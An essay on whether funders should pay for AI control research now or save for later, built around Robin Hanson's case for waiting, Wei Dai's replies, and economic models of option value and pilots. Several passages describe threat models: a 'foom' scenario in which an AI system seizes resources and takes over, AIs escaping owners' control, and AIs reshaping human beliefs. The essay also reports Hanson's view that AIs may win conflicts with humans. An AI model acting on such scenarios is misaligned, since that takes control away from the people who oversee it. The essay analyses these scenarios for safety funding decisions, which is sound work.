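# Whether to fund AI control research now or save the money for later research or influence

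## The three choices and the case for waiting

Some philanthropists and researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They want to spend money or working years on making that change go well, but they disagree about when. One camp wants research on keeping advanced AI under human control to start long before the most powerful systems exist. The other expects most early research to address the wrong problems, and would rather invest the money and spend it once people can see the systems and their faults. The dispute goes back at least to the late 2000s, when the economist Robin Hanson argued about it on a shared blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, then one of the few people writing about the dangers of advanced AI.

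A funder with a fixed sum, whose only aim is that advanced AI turns out well, has three choices. The funder can pay for AI control research now, invest the money to pay for the same research later when people understand AI better, or invest it to buy influence later. Influence means any lasting ability to affect how people build, govern or use AI, whether through company shares, a hand in writing laws, a trusted position or wealth itself. Both kinds of saving are forms of deferral, which means keeping back money or labour now to use on the same goal later. Saving for research works only if there is still time to do the research after the funder has learned what to study, while saving for influence works only if money can still buy it. A researcher planning a career has much the same choice, with skills and reputation in place of savings.

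AI control research, in the older and broader sense, is research on keeping advanced AI systems doing what people intend. It includes alignment, the attempt to give a system the right aims in the first place. When Hanson discussed such work in 2017, he listed kill switches, prior approval for an AI's actions and the design of its motives together. Technical writers now often use "AI control" more narrowly, for safeguards that stop a model from doing serious damage even if its developers suspect it of working against them. The funder could support research in this narrower field, but Hanson's arguments are about the whole of the broader one.

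### Why Hanson would wait

Hanson teaches at George Mason University and previously spent years as an AI researcher. Richard Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists seven of Hanson's main pieces on the subject, from October 2009 to June 2022. The plainest statement of the case for waiting is in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019. Hanson agreed there that AI will be a large part of the world when it arrives and will at some point deserve a fair bit of effort, but he disagreed about when that effort should start. He said people should wait to work on most problems until they have appeared in some substantial form, so anyone who wants to start early needs to argue that this problem is an exception.

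He gave two reasons for that default. The first is that people will know more later. In 2019 nobody knew how future systems would be structured, how they would fit into the economy, or on what terms people would buy and use them. The second is that saved money grows. Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) argues that investing money now, instead of spending it on analysis, leaves far more to spend on analysis later. How much more depends on returns and the time available. Both reasons apply equally to delaying work on any distant problem, which is why so much of the dispute is about whether AI is an exception.

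Hanson also claims that people have historically controlled a technology by knowing its concrete details, at least in most cases. Engineers designing a nuclear plant go through the plans, ask what happens if a strut breaks, a pipe bursts, or two parts fail together, and change the design accordingly. Most of the failures they imagine never occur, so Hanson grants that people can usefully study accidents that have not happened yet. But he doubts that they can do it from an abstract description, without plans. Cars are easier still, because each crash is small and local and there are plenty to learn from. In the interview he was happy for people to work on computer security and deep fakes, because those problems already existed.

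He was "mostly skeptical" that AI would bring large dangers that people have to coordinate against before any concrete sign of them appears. The economist Roger Myerson (2026), by contrast, fears in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that unless people try to understand AI's effects beforehand, they may discover its capacity for harm only when it is too late to prevent it. The two expect different kinds of failure. If AI goes wrong often and on a small scale, people lose little by waiting and learn a lot, but they can't learn from a first serious failure that is also the last.

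The historical claim is also a weaker argument for waiting in 2026 than it was in 2019, because researchers now have capable systems on which to do some of the work Hanson wanted to put off. His reasoning still counts against working now on systems whose design nobody can yet describe.

### Who deals with failures in the meantime

Waiting would be reckless if nothing kept AI under control in the meantime. Hanson answered this worry in 2017 by comparing AI with organisations. Firms, cities and nations are far more powerful than most individuals, and in his view smarter too, yet people keep them mostly under control without approving each action in advance or knowing much about their motives. Victims of a rogue firm can sue it, customers can leave, associates can shun it for breaking informal norms, and political coalitions can exclude it. Hanson conceded that these methods sometimes fail,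 and cited wars, revolutions, theft and lies.

*Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* applies the comparison to AI. If an AI that schedules a taxi firm's cars stops sending them where the passengers are, the firm will quickly notice and replace it. An AI that runs the whole firm, or an army, could do substantial damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But owners already face the risk of a coup by human managers or officers, and Hanson thinks the usual precautions are mostly enough. The loss also falls mainly on whoever lost control. Bystanders have more to fear from other people's cars, planes and nuclear plants, and he relies on liability, backed by insurance, to cover those losses.

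This may be the most important part of the case for a philanthropist, because it affects who should pay. If the owners of an AI system stand to lose most when it escapes their control, they have good reason to fund control research themselves, and a donor's money adds less. This reasoning gets weaker as the possible loss grows. Hanson's bystander can relax if the owner can cover the damage, but no owner or insurer could cover the ruin of a whole country, and a firm that could never pay for a disaster has too little reason to prevent one.

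Others besides Hanson defend the wider assumption that AI belongs in the same class as earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor group AI with electricity and the internet. They accept that it may be transformative but reject treating it as something like a separate species.

### The year 1000

Part of the interview covered field-building, which means recruiting and training people now so that a body of experts exists by the time the world needs one. Hanson compared this to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with today's major problems, such as nuclear war, social media addiction, the concentration of capital, and invasions of privacy by the police. They could not have founded a useful field of nuclear-conflict studies. Even if somebody had worked out that rivals are sometimes better off with a treaty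 against building a weapon, people could have done little with the idea. Hanson concluded that people should build a field shortly before they need it, and that the time it takes to build should roughly match the time remaining. If the two differ by a factor of ten or a thousand, he told AI Impacts, "then that's crazy."

The comparison is vivid because everyone knows that in the year 1000 nuclear weapons were more than nine centuries off. It cannot show that advanced AI is also far off, which needs separate evidence. In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* (2026), gives even odds that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. If a forecast like that is right, a physicist in the 1930s is a better comparison than a monk in the year 1000, and by Hanson's own rule people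 should build the field at once.

Hanson more or less accepted this. When Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, described research that assumes advanced AI will look much like current techniques, he replied that the issue was how plausible it was to get broad human-level AI that way within 20 years. He had no objection to the research given that assumption, but he thought the assumption unlikely.

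### The two exceptions

In 2017 Hanson named two possible main reasons for society as a whole, as distinct from the people running particular AI projects, to worry about AI risk. One is foom, a scenario in which one small AI project quickly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world together. The other is a desire for a current generation to tightly control all future ones.

In his account, foom takes hours to months and starts when a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, finds a big innovation in the architecture of its AI system. The system improves so much that it and the team soon find several more such innovations. (Alternatively, the system crosses some natural threshold past which a larger system gains abilities out of proportion to its size.) Everyone else, including rival AI teams, improves much less over the same period. The system becomes better than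 the entire rest of the world at either stealing resources or improving its own abilities, and uses that advantage to take over.

Foom, as Hanson meant it, requires one small project to outrun all the others combined. A person can reject foom and still believe that machines will soon be much smarter than people and that a world full of such machines will grow far faster than today's. According to 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines*, many experts in early 2026 suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid growth in AI ability. If many firms share in that growth, it is not foom in Hanson's sense.

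Hanson accepts that his case for waiting fails if foom is coming. Courts, competitors and coalitions cannot restrain something stronger than all of them, so safety would depend more on how the system was designed at the start. Any chance to affect that design would come before the event, and since nobody can say when the event will come, the work would have to begin now. Hanson called this "a perfectly plausible argument given that scenario." He gives the scenario a low probability because he expects AI to be about as lumpy as other technologies, where lumpiness is the extent to which progress comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. On his account, that low probability greatly reduces the value of early work but does not bring it to zero.

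The second exception depends on what the funder wants more than on the technology. Every generation so far has slowly lost control of the world to its successors. The old can live comfortably on their savings, but they no longer rule, and wills and contracts have not changed that. This precedent is discouraging for anyone who plans to save now and buy lasting influence later. Some people find this loss of control unacceptable when the successors may be machines, and anyone who wants to prevent it has a reason to start early even if AI develops slowly and smoothly. Hanson thinks the problem is very hard and "not obviously worth solving."

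Many people who worry about AI would say that neither exception describes them, which Hanson has found puzzling. He told AI Impacts about an exchange that shows why. He had read an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano as a claim about agency, the problem of getting someone who works for you to act in your interest, and replied that the economic literature does not find this problem worse when the agent is smarter. Christiano answered that he had not been making a claim about agency. Hanson said that, either way, an argument that the consequences might be especially bad is a reason to spend more at some point, but does not by itself show that the spending should come early. That seems right, so an argument for acting now has to identify something that will be harder or impossible to do later.

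### Keeping watch, and crying wolf

Hanson still recommends some spending now. He said in the interview that even when it is the wrong time to work on a problem, some people should be asking whether the time has come, and they need to know the subject to do that well. He thought ten or a dozen people might be enough and a hundred probably would be, though the higher figure would be easier to justify if the work also advanced related subjects such as decision theory. He was also open to a tracking system that would alert people when the time for field-building arrived. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* he had no complaint about small groups exploring unlikely scenarios on proportionally small budgets, but it bothered him that such a large share of the people who think seriously about the long-term future had settled on this one.

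He also worried that the crowd's early alarms use up credibility. Space colonisation enthusiasts have been saying for 50 years that the time is now, and they have always been wrong, so people discount anyone who repeats it. When the time does come, the world may wait too long. People have been warning about robots for even longer. In computer security, experts give cautious warnings without 100,000 fans shouting alongside them, and people believe the experts are roughly right, though firms often ignore their advice.

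The worry applies to publicity much more than to research. A funder could pay for years of quiet technical work without frightening anyone. The record on publicity in 2026 is mixed. Meghan Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, calls the latest alarm "another cycle of hype and mania," which is the weariness Hanson predicted. But she also reports that this cycle was big enough to get Washington's attention, with more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation and a flurry of new action from states and cities. Politicians were still listening after decades of earlier warnings.

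### Whether Hanson has changed his mind

His conclusion had not changed as of 2026, but he now argues for it on different grounds. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's reply, quotes his restatement from 2023. Hanson wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably go through a transition lasting about a decade, some time in the next few centuries. After that, it may double every few months or faster, compared with every fifteen years or so now. His timescale was still centuries, and he expected the explosive growth to be in the economy as a whole.

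Hanson's later argument is less about timing. As Joe Carlsmith reconstructs it in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, people who fear future AIs more than future humans believe that AIs are more likely to kill, steal and seize power, or more likely to have values that would leave the future nearly worthless. Hanson thinks both beliefs are false, so he attributes the extra fear to partiality for one's own group.

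Hanson takes the same line against a proposed pause in AI development in his 2026 post *this time is always different*. He writes that AIs are our descendants, and that we should expect them to differ from us, disagree with us and win conflicts with us. They might kill their ancestors, but he thinks that is "hardly something to expect," and he would use liability to modestly deter the worse scenarios. He argues that most big changes were unprecedented in some respect and that regions that blocked them have on average done badly, and he sees no concrete reason to think AI is unusually dangerous by comparison. He adds that people learn about AI mostly from experience with it, so they would learn little during a pause. When a reader suggested that he had dropped his old view that human-level AI was decades or centuries away, Hanson answered that he had said nothing about timescales in the post,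 which leaves it unclear whether he still holds that view. By late October 2026 he was writing mostly about culture and morality, and his most recent post on AI was "Don't Other AIs," from September.

The newer argument helps the funder less than the older one did. Funding control research doesn't block any technology, so the poor record of attempts to block technologies hardly bears on it. And a funder who wants AI to keep doing what people intend will not be much reassured that AIs will win their conflicts with us. Hanson now mainly disputes whether that aim deserves so much weight. His earlier work more or less took the aim for granted and asked when to pursue it, so a funder choosing between the three options has to answer the earlier work.

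### What the decision turns on

- How much do money and knowledge grow while the funder waits, and how likely is it that the chance to use them disappears first?
- Will there be a recognisable warning, early enough for saved money to become finished research?
- Which research keeps its value if someone does it now, and which will people have to redo once they can see the systems it was meant for?
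- Could later AI systems do the research better and more cheaply? William MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask when people can leave a challenge to a superintelligence that shares their aims, and they single out challenges that arise early and opportunities that close early.
- Will influence over AI be on sale later, at a price the fund can pay, and will wealth still carry power by then?
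- What are other funders doing, and how much should this one spend each year as the answers change?

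## Working out what waiting is worth

If a fund is too small for its spending to noticeably change what the next dollar achieves in the field, the funder can choose between paying for control research now and saving for the same research later by doing one multiplication.

Take one dollar, and give the good it does as research today the value 1. If the funder invests that dollar for T years at a yearly return of r, it grows to (1 + r)^T dollars. Each of them is k times as useful as a dollar today, because people know more by then about what to study. The money can still help only with probability s, since AI may have arrived first, or the fund may have lost its money or its purpose. Other donors will probably have moved in too and paid for the best projects, which cuts what a dollar achieves to a fraction c. That last effect is crowding. Waiting wins if

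(1 + r)^T × k × s × c > 1

Two cases with invented figures show how far apart the answers can be. Suppose the problem is 30 years off and savings earn 5% a year, and so grow 4.3-fold. Better knowledge makes each dollar ten times as useful (the philosopher Toby Ord has also guessed at a tenfold difference), the money has a 90% chance of still being in time, and crowding halves what a dollar does. The product is about 19, so the funder should wait. Now suppose the problem is two years off. The fund holds AI shares that return 30% a year, so it grows 1.69-fold, but two years of learning make each dollar only 1.5 times as useful, the money has a 60% chance of being in time, and a rush of other donors cuts what a dollar does by 60%. The product is about 0.6, so the funder should spend now.

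| Input | Distant case | Answer flips at | Near case | Answer flips at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly return, r | 5% | a loss of 4.9% | 30% | 67% |
| Gain from knowledge, k | 10 | 0.51 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance of being in time, s | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Crowding, c | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 0.66 |

The result for the distant case is hard to overturn. Waiting still wins by 4.5 to 1 with no return on savings, and by almost 2 to 1 if nobody learns anything in 30 years. The input most likely to overturn it is s, the chance of being in time. If the opportunity has a 10% chance of closing each year, s is only about 4% after 30 years, so a value of 5% is less extreme than it sounds. At that level the product drops to 0.9 and waiting loses.

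The decision is much closer in the near case. Removing every risk of being late raises the product only to 1.01, so crowding and slow learning matter as much as the deadline in the choice to spend now. If k were 2 and c were 0.5, both modest changes, the result would narrowly favor waiting.

The closest published analysis to this test is the *Investing to give report* (2020) by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their donations. The report considers a donor, Mary, who can give $1 million now or invest it in share index funds for ten years and then give. It multiplies the financial return by the chance that the money still goes to high-impact work, and by the change in how much good the best available projects do per dollar (roughly k and c together). It estimates that Mary has a 70% chance of doing more good by investing, and that on average she does nine times as much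 good, with a 90% range from 0.1 to nearly 40 times.

The 70% comes mostly from the stock market, which in a typical decade doubles an investor's money before inflation. The ninefold average comes mostly from learning, because many of the experts Founders Pledge surveyed saw a meaningful chance that new knowledge would make giving more than ten times as effective, and a few very good outcomes pull the average up. The advantage is smaller where researchers already know more. For helping people alive today, the average was 2.1 and the chance of doing better by investing was 50%. Founders Pledge acknowledged that the experts disagreed and that the survey had important limitations. It thought a well-designed fund could mostly prevent Mary's managers from changing their aims or losing control of her money. A funder of AI research also has to consider that AI might arrive early, a risk that Mary's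 case hardly covers and that no fund design can prevent.

### What the multiplication misses

Multiplying four averages gives the right answer only if the inputs are independent, and here they probably aren't. Suppose people learn most about AI control when powerful systems suddenly appear, which is also when the least time remains. In half of the possible futures, k is 19 and s is 0.1; in the other half, k is 1 and s is 0.9. The averages are 10 and 0.5, and their product is 5. But the products in the two cases are 1.9 and 0.9, which average 1.4. Returns and crowding may also be correlated, since a boom in AI shares enriches other donors too.

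The formula also assumes that research must be ready on one date. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) instead treats research as protecting people continuously. Li Gan, an economist, models an AI company that divides its computing power among building more capable systems, making them safer and serving customers. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers the danger at every later moment, so knowledge gained earlier protects against more of the danger. If danger were spread evenly over ten years, research that halved it would prevent twice as much harm if completed at the start as at the midpoint. Under these assumptions, a funder would multiply the value of a five-year wait by another 0.5. In Gan's main scenario, shifting computing power from customers to safety early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The scenario assumes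 the 75% figure, so the pattern is more informative than the numbers.

Some early spending is also a form of investment. Training a researcher now, or persuading another donor to save for the same cause, makes more people or money available later. Founders Pledge excluded such gifts from Mary's choice, but thought their returns could in principle match or beat those of the stock market. The test also assumes a small fund, and a fund above roughly $100 million is too large because its own spending causes diminishing returns.

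A product below 1 for one value of T shows only that spending now beats waiting exactly that long. A different wait might still beat spending now, so the funder has to try several dates. If the yearly rates stay constant, checking one year is enough. Waiting another year is better than spending now if returns and learning together add more than crowding and the risk of being late take away.

### Where the value of learning comes from

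The factor k combines everything a funder might learn. Economists have a more exact account of why choosing after learning is better, called option value, which was first developed for decisions about wild land. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the basic form of a model that Anthony Fisher and Kenneth Arrow published in 1974. In each of two periods, a planner can preserve a piece of land or develop it. Development is irreversible, and the planner learns its true benefits only at the start of the second period.

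A careless planner works out the average future benefit of each choice and acts as if nothing more will come to light. A careful one notices that preserving the land now leaves the second choice open, and that this choice can fit whatever turns out to be true. The difference between their valuations of preserving the land is

E[max] − max[E]

where E means the average over the possible futures. The expression takes the average of the best choices, made after learning, and subtracts the best average that a single choice made in advance can reach. It is never negative, because someone who has learned more can always make the choice they would have made anyway. The result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. In the same year Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain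 values with their averages take irreversible decisions too often.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized related ideas about business investment in a 1994 book. A firm that can build a factory now or next year holds something like a call option, the right to buy a share at a set price. Building the factory uses up the option. Under a rule that goes back at least to Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), a firm should invest only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information that waiting will bring.

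In an invented example, an AI funder has ten units of money and two possible research directions. One is right and the other is worthless, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Committing now yields 5 on average, whether the funder bets everything on one direction or splits the money. If the funder waits until the right direction is clear, all ten units go to it, but only if there is still time. If the chance of still having time is q, waiting yields 10q on average, so it is better than committing now when q is above one half. This is the earlier test with k = 2, s = q, and no returns or crowding.

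If the funder is 80% sure of one direction instead of evenly split, committing now yields 8 on average, and waiting is better only if the chance of being in time is above 80%. In general, that chance has to exceed the funder's present chance of being right. The case for waiting therefore gets weaker as the funder's knowledge improves, even if the deadline hasn't moved.

Learning can have value even when a funder should not wait, as Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?*. Fisher had argued that the environmental economists and Dixit and Pindyck were measuring the same thing. Traeger shows that the environmental economists measure what learning is worth to someone who has already postponed, while Dixit and Pindyck measure the net gain from postponing. With even odds and q at 0.8, a funder who waits and then chooses blindly gets 4, and one who waits and learns gets 8. Learning is therefore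 worth 4, and so is the ability to spend late without learning. Traeger's rule is to act now only if acting is worth more than the sum of these two values. Acting now is worth 5 and the sum is 8, so the funder should wait, for a net gain of 3. With q at 0.4, learning is still worth 2 to a funder who has postponed, but the sum is only 4, so the funder should commit now.

Under the rules Gan tested, a regulator who commits to fixed shares of computing power before knowing how well safety research works loses little, unless the safety work also makes AI more capable. This seems to count against the argument above, but Gan's regulator is deciding how much computing power to give safety research as a whole. A funder who doesn't know which research direction is right has more to gain from learning, since the wrong one may be worth nothing.

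### Spent money and lost time

Founders Pledge argued that if donors invest, "the only option we lose is to give now." Giving now rules out all the other options. An investor can also wait for an unusually good opportunity and fund it quickly, but only if they are free to choose when to give. Benjamin Franklin gave up that freedom when he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be spent in full only after 200 years. By 1990 the money had grown to $5 million in Boston and $2.3 million in Philadelphia, but if a better use for it had appeared in 1850, that use would have had to wait.

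The argument is right that a funder can't recover money spent on the wrong research, but it doesn't fully account for the fact that a funder who waits five years can't recover that time either. If only the spending were irreversible, there would always be time to act, so q would be 1 and waiting would be worth 10, compared with 5 for committing. If only the lost time were irreversible, and researchers could refund whatever they had spent on the wrong direction, the funder should start at once and switch after learning more. In practice both losses are permanent, so irreversibility alone can't settle whether to wait.

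Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, makes the same point about pollution, where the two kinds of irreversibility "work in opposite directions." His example is a policy that ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year at an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, but in ten years people will learn whether the figure is really $10 or $30, with even odds. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation favours adopting the policy now by $0.5 billion. However, waiting to find out would save an expected $1.330 billion and allow $1.243 billion of damage, so waiting is slightly better. That calculation assumes that 2% of the pollution disappears each year. If only 1% does, the damage lasts longer, the benefit of acting now rises to $1.492 billion, and acting now is better.

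Pindyck also found that waiting becomes much more attractive if the possible damage is $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30, even though the average is the same. Waiting is valuable because the problem may turn out to be mild, in which case the $2 billion would have been wasted. Making the bad outcome worse adds nothing to the case for acting now if the average stays the same. This is a strong argument for waiting in the case of pollution, because people in his model who get the bad news after ten years can still stop emitting, and have lost only the damage done in the meantime. It is a weaker argument for saving in the case of AI, because if advanced AI escapes human control, there may be no decision left to make after ten years.

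### Learning that comes with time and learning that costs money

Waiting has option value only if the funder learns by waiting (Fisher's condition). If the funder learns nothing about the two research directions just by waiting, they still choose blindly and get 5q, which is always less than the 5 from committing at once.

Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, gives a pair of small examples that separate the two kinds of learning.

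- A project pays $2.80 on completion. A first phase costs $1, and there is an even chance that it finishes the job. Otherwise a second phase costs another $4. The expected cost is $3, so the project looks like a loss of $0.20. But the firm can stop after phase one, and on that plan it gains $0.40 on average. It should start, because only spending the first dollar shows how hard the job is.
- A project pays $3.20 and costs $3 today. Next period the cost will be $2 or $4, with even odds, whatever the firm does. Investing now gains $0.20. Waiting, and investing only if the cost falls, gains $0.60 on average.

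Uncertainty is a reason to wait if the answer will become known anyway, but a reason to start if doing the work is the only way to learn it. Pindyck cites earlier economists who used similar reasoning about synthetic fuel, where the information about costs gained from a demonstration plant could justify building it early.

A funder who waits will learn what the next generation of AI systems looks like without paying for it, because companies are building those systems anyway. But people will find out whether a particular method keeps such a system under control only if somebody pays to test it. A small funder can also learn for free from research that other donors pay for, which is a real reason to let them go first. If every donor waits, though, there will be no such research to learn from.

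*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo 2026) models both kinds of learning at once, for a technology instead of a fund. People learn about the technology's dangers by doing, which means scaling it up, and by waiting, which means letting time pass at a given scale. Scaling up is irreversible, so learning by doing risks scaling a dangerous technology too far. Waiting delays the benefits. A firm that goes slowly keeps the option of holding the technology at a low level if bad news comes later. The two sources of learning need not be independent in the model, because some side effects may appear only after a technology has been scaled up and enough time has passed.

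Their result supports a patient funder less than it may seem to, because saving money doesn't slow AI down. In the model, waiting means that time passes while the technology stays at the same scale. A donor who saves for five years lets time pass while AI companies scale up, and so gets the learning that comes from both but also takes on the risk that comes from scaling. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slower scaling also gives people time to reduce the harms, for example through AI safety research. Somebody has to pay for that research during the delay. Still, the years since the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in large AI experiments give the saver some support, because a funder who waited then has learned from continued scaling without spending anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the letter now seems premature, because more powerful systems haven't caused significant harm and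 people have learned a great deal from continued scaling.

### Buying information with a small pilot

When learning costs money, the funder can pay for a little of it before deciding how to use the rest of the money. In the earlier example, the fund has ten units and two equally likely directions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pilot study costs one unit, picks the right direction 80% of the time, and has a 90% chance of finishing early enough for the other nine units to be useful. The expected yield is 9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 6.5. That beats committing everything now, which has an expected yield of 5. It also beats waiting without a pilot, unless the chance of being in time after the full wait is above about 65%.

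But the funder would do better to commit without a pilot if the pilot picked the right direction less than 62% of the time or used up more than about three of the ten units. A serious experiment may cost more than a very small donor's whole fund, but small donors can pool their money or wait for the results of other people's pilots.

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) works out the same three-way choice for a company that can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait to see how good next year's AI is. Deploying costs 2 units, which the company can't recover. A pilot costs 0.12 and earns nothing directly, but raises the company's skill in using AI from 0.8 to 1.2. Profit before costs is skill multiplied by AI quality, so a later deployment breaks even at a quality of 2.5 without the pilot and 1.67 after it. If the expected quality is 1.8, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014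 and deploying now −0.098.

A pilot is better than waiting if and only if it raises the expected value of the later decision, in today's money, by more than the pilot costs. If a demonstration yields no transferable lessons, the money spent on it is lost, however impressive it looks. A study of one AI model's quirks may be worthless once a new model replaces that one.

These results assume that a system deployed now captures only 20% of the next year's improvement in AI. If it captures 80%, immediate deployment becomes the best choice, at 0.358. For a research funder, the corresponding question is how much of today's research will still apply to future systems. If most of it will, the funder has less reason to stop at a pilot.

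Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI companies, and chose the numbers to illustrate the model, not to estimate real returns. The parallel with the funder is also imperfect. The basic model gives the company no deadline, though Tewari allows for competition by subtracting a cost of delay from the value of both piloting and waiting. This cost plays the same role as q in the funder's case. The model also treats the learning from a pilot as certain, whereas a real pilot can give a misleading result. Tewari warns that a company may go on paying for a pilot indefinitely if it hasn't decided what result would lead to full deployment and what result would end the pilot. The same warning applies to a funder, who can avoid the problem by writing down, before the first grant, which findings would release the rest of the money and by what date.

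## Judging whether warning will come in time

A funder who saves for later research is counting on a recognisable warning sign that leaves enough time to hire researchers, finish the work and get AI developers to use it. How likely that is depends largely on how lumpy AI progress is. People can watch advanced AI approach if progress comes in many small steps, but not if it comes in one large jump.

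### One jump or a hundred steps

Hanson described the extreme case to AI Impacts in 2019. If AI will arrive all at once, at a random time, after an average wait of two centuries, then it has a 1-in-200 chance of arriving in any given year, including next year. That chance is high for an event this large, and no year would look different from the one before, so the work has to start early. If progress is smooth instead, the wait might be 10% shorter or longer than two centuries, and today's funder can wait.

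A simple model fills in the range between the two. Let AI require n equal steps, each of which comes at a random time, and keep the average total wait at 200 years. The typical error in that estimate is then 200/√n years. (The step counts are invented for illustration.)

| Steps needed | Typical error | Chance that AI arrives within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 9.5% |
| 2 | 141 years | 1.8% |
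| 4 | 100 years | 0.08% |
| 100 | 20 years | practically zero |

Dividing the difficulty into two steps instead of one removes more than four-fifths of the early risk, so Hanson's argument doesn't require very smooth progress. If the wait averages two centuries, lumpy progress is a strong reason to start now only when nearly all the difficulty is in a single step.

But the model assumes that people know the average wait. Suppose progress is perfectly steady, but the funder can't tell whether AI is 20 years away or 380, with even odds. The average is still 200 years, yet the chance of arrival within 20 years is now 50%. Hanson acknowledged that someone with no idea how close we are again faces something like a random arrival. He answered that people can roughly tell they are not almost there, and that if the first half of the work took many decades, the second half is unlikely to take five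 years. So his argument depends on both smooth progress and someone being able to measure how much is left.

### What Hanson's evidence can show

Hanson's argument that progress is smooth relied first on citations, which he called one of the most concrete measures of lumpiness available. Most papers get few citations, and the most cited papers account for a fairly small share of the total, so knowledge seems to grow mainly by small additions. Because this pattern is the same in every field, even mathematics, it can't show whether AI is lumpier than other subjects. Hanson allowed that fields might differ in some more fundamental way.

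He also recalled a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. The curve has steps, but the biggest are a small fraction of the total improvement. This is better evidence than citations because it tracks what the machines could do, though it covers only one technology.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a top Go professional in 2016, looked like a jump. Hanson agreed, but thought the jump was no larger than others in 70 years of computing. He mentioned an analysis that found AlphaGo was ahead of the trend for its date but on trend for the computing power it used.

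That finding supports his view of innovation more than it helps a funder, who needs to know how many years of warning to expect. Even if ability rises smoothly with computing power, it will jump from one year to the next if companies suddenly buy ten times as much computing power.

Hanson placed earlier AI booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s. Each time, people pointed to impressive demonstrations and concluded that machines would soon do everything. Excitement is therefore a poor sign that advanced AI is near. But the earlier failures can't show that the current boom will end the same way, since the last boom before advanced AI would also come after a string of failed ones.

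Human evolution may be the most awkward case for Hanson. He accepts that human brains have much the same architecture as chimpanzee brains, and that a few modest improvements in watching others, copying them and controlling fine movements took our ancestors past a threshold at which they could accumulate culture. After that, they advanced rapidly. Each change was small, which fits his view of innovation, but the consequences for every other species were enormous. Small changes in how a system works can therefore greatly increase its effect on the world.

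Hanson said he would change his mind if he saw a single innovation make a large difference to a system's performance. He suggested that researchers build AI systems with different architectures, vary the effort put into each, and measure how much the architecture matters. An architecture that improves performance by 10% hardly affects when AI arrives, but one that multiplies it by 10 or 100 could suddenly put one team far ahead of the others.

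### Urgency without foom

Gradual progress gives people time, but possibly less than the research needs. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* argues that if advanced AI takes N years and the research to make it safe takes N + 5, the world is in trouble however gradually the AI develops. Accidents along the way would show people the problem, but the research would still finish five years too late.

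Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, gave four more specific reasons in February 2019. He was answering Hanson's claim that foom was still the main reason for society to worry.

- Property rights probably won't survive a large gap in ability between people and AIs, even if many AIs share the advantage.
- Giving an AI the right values, and keeping them from drifting, is an extra constraint on its design that costs a lot both to build and to run. If the first human-level AIs lack it, aligned ones may never catch up.
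- AI's share of the economy could grow slowly by the standards of AIs and quickly by ours, so that human values control very little by the time anyone has solved the problem.
- Superintelligent AI may follow soon after human-level AI. It could change what people believe and want, and a person without an equally capable, aligned AI would have no defence.

Hanson has said that an argument that AI could turn out badly doesn't by itself show that work should start early. The second and fourth reasons answer this objection best, because each involves something that gets harder with delay. Once unaligned systems dominate the market, an aligned one has to displace them, and people whose beliefs an AI has already distorted may no longer want to fix anything. Another commenter objected to the second reason, arguing that developers already have to make an AI controllable because an uncontrollable one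 is useless. That seems right for ordinary control, but much less so for lasting agreement with human values, which customers may not notice is missing.

Hanson gave a general reply to the four reasons, saying that his usual case for waiting, that knowledge improves and savings grow, holds wherever there will be warning. Dai agreed that this makes the starting date a matter of judgement, and suggested that the right warning signs might already have passed. Paul Christiano, after all, thought foom fairly unlikely and still considered the work urgent. Hanson said that advanced AI wasn't remotely close and that he didn't believe people who thought they saw signs of it. He added that researchers in every field ask for more money for their field, so outsiders need a higher standard of proof. Dai pointed out that Christiano could earn more elsewhere and was paying for other people's research himself.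 That weakens the suspicion of a financial motive, though people who choose to work on a danger will still tend to be those who find it pressing.

Hanson wanted a good argument that AI was coming soon enough to justify a lot of work, and Dai conceded that he knew of no really good one for the next few decades. Dai argued instead that safe designs may depend on hard philosophical problems that could take a century to solve, in which case waiting for a clear ten-year warning before starting would be hopeless. Hanson doubted that such philosophy would help much and expected useful work to begin once people could see the actual systems. Neither showed the other to be wrong, but Dai's claim matters more for timing because, if it is true, even a very early warning comes too late.

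They also disagreed about whether saving money would preserve what the field needs. Dai argued that the field was short of talented people more than of money, and that a fund opened at the first clear warning would compete with many other funds for the same few researchers. Hanson answered that if nothing can be moved from now to later, there is nothing to discuss. Dai's point still holds because it is about crowding. Even a donor who can save money for later may not be able to save the talent the field lacks.

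Finally, Dai asked how likely early AI would have to be before substantial work became worthwhile. Hanson gave no figure in the thread.
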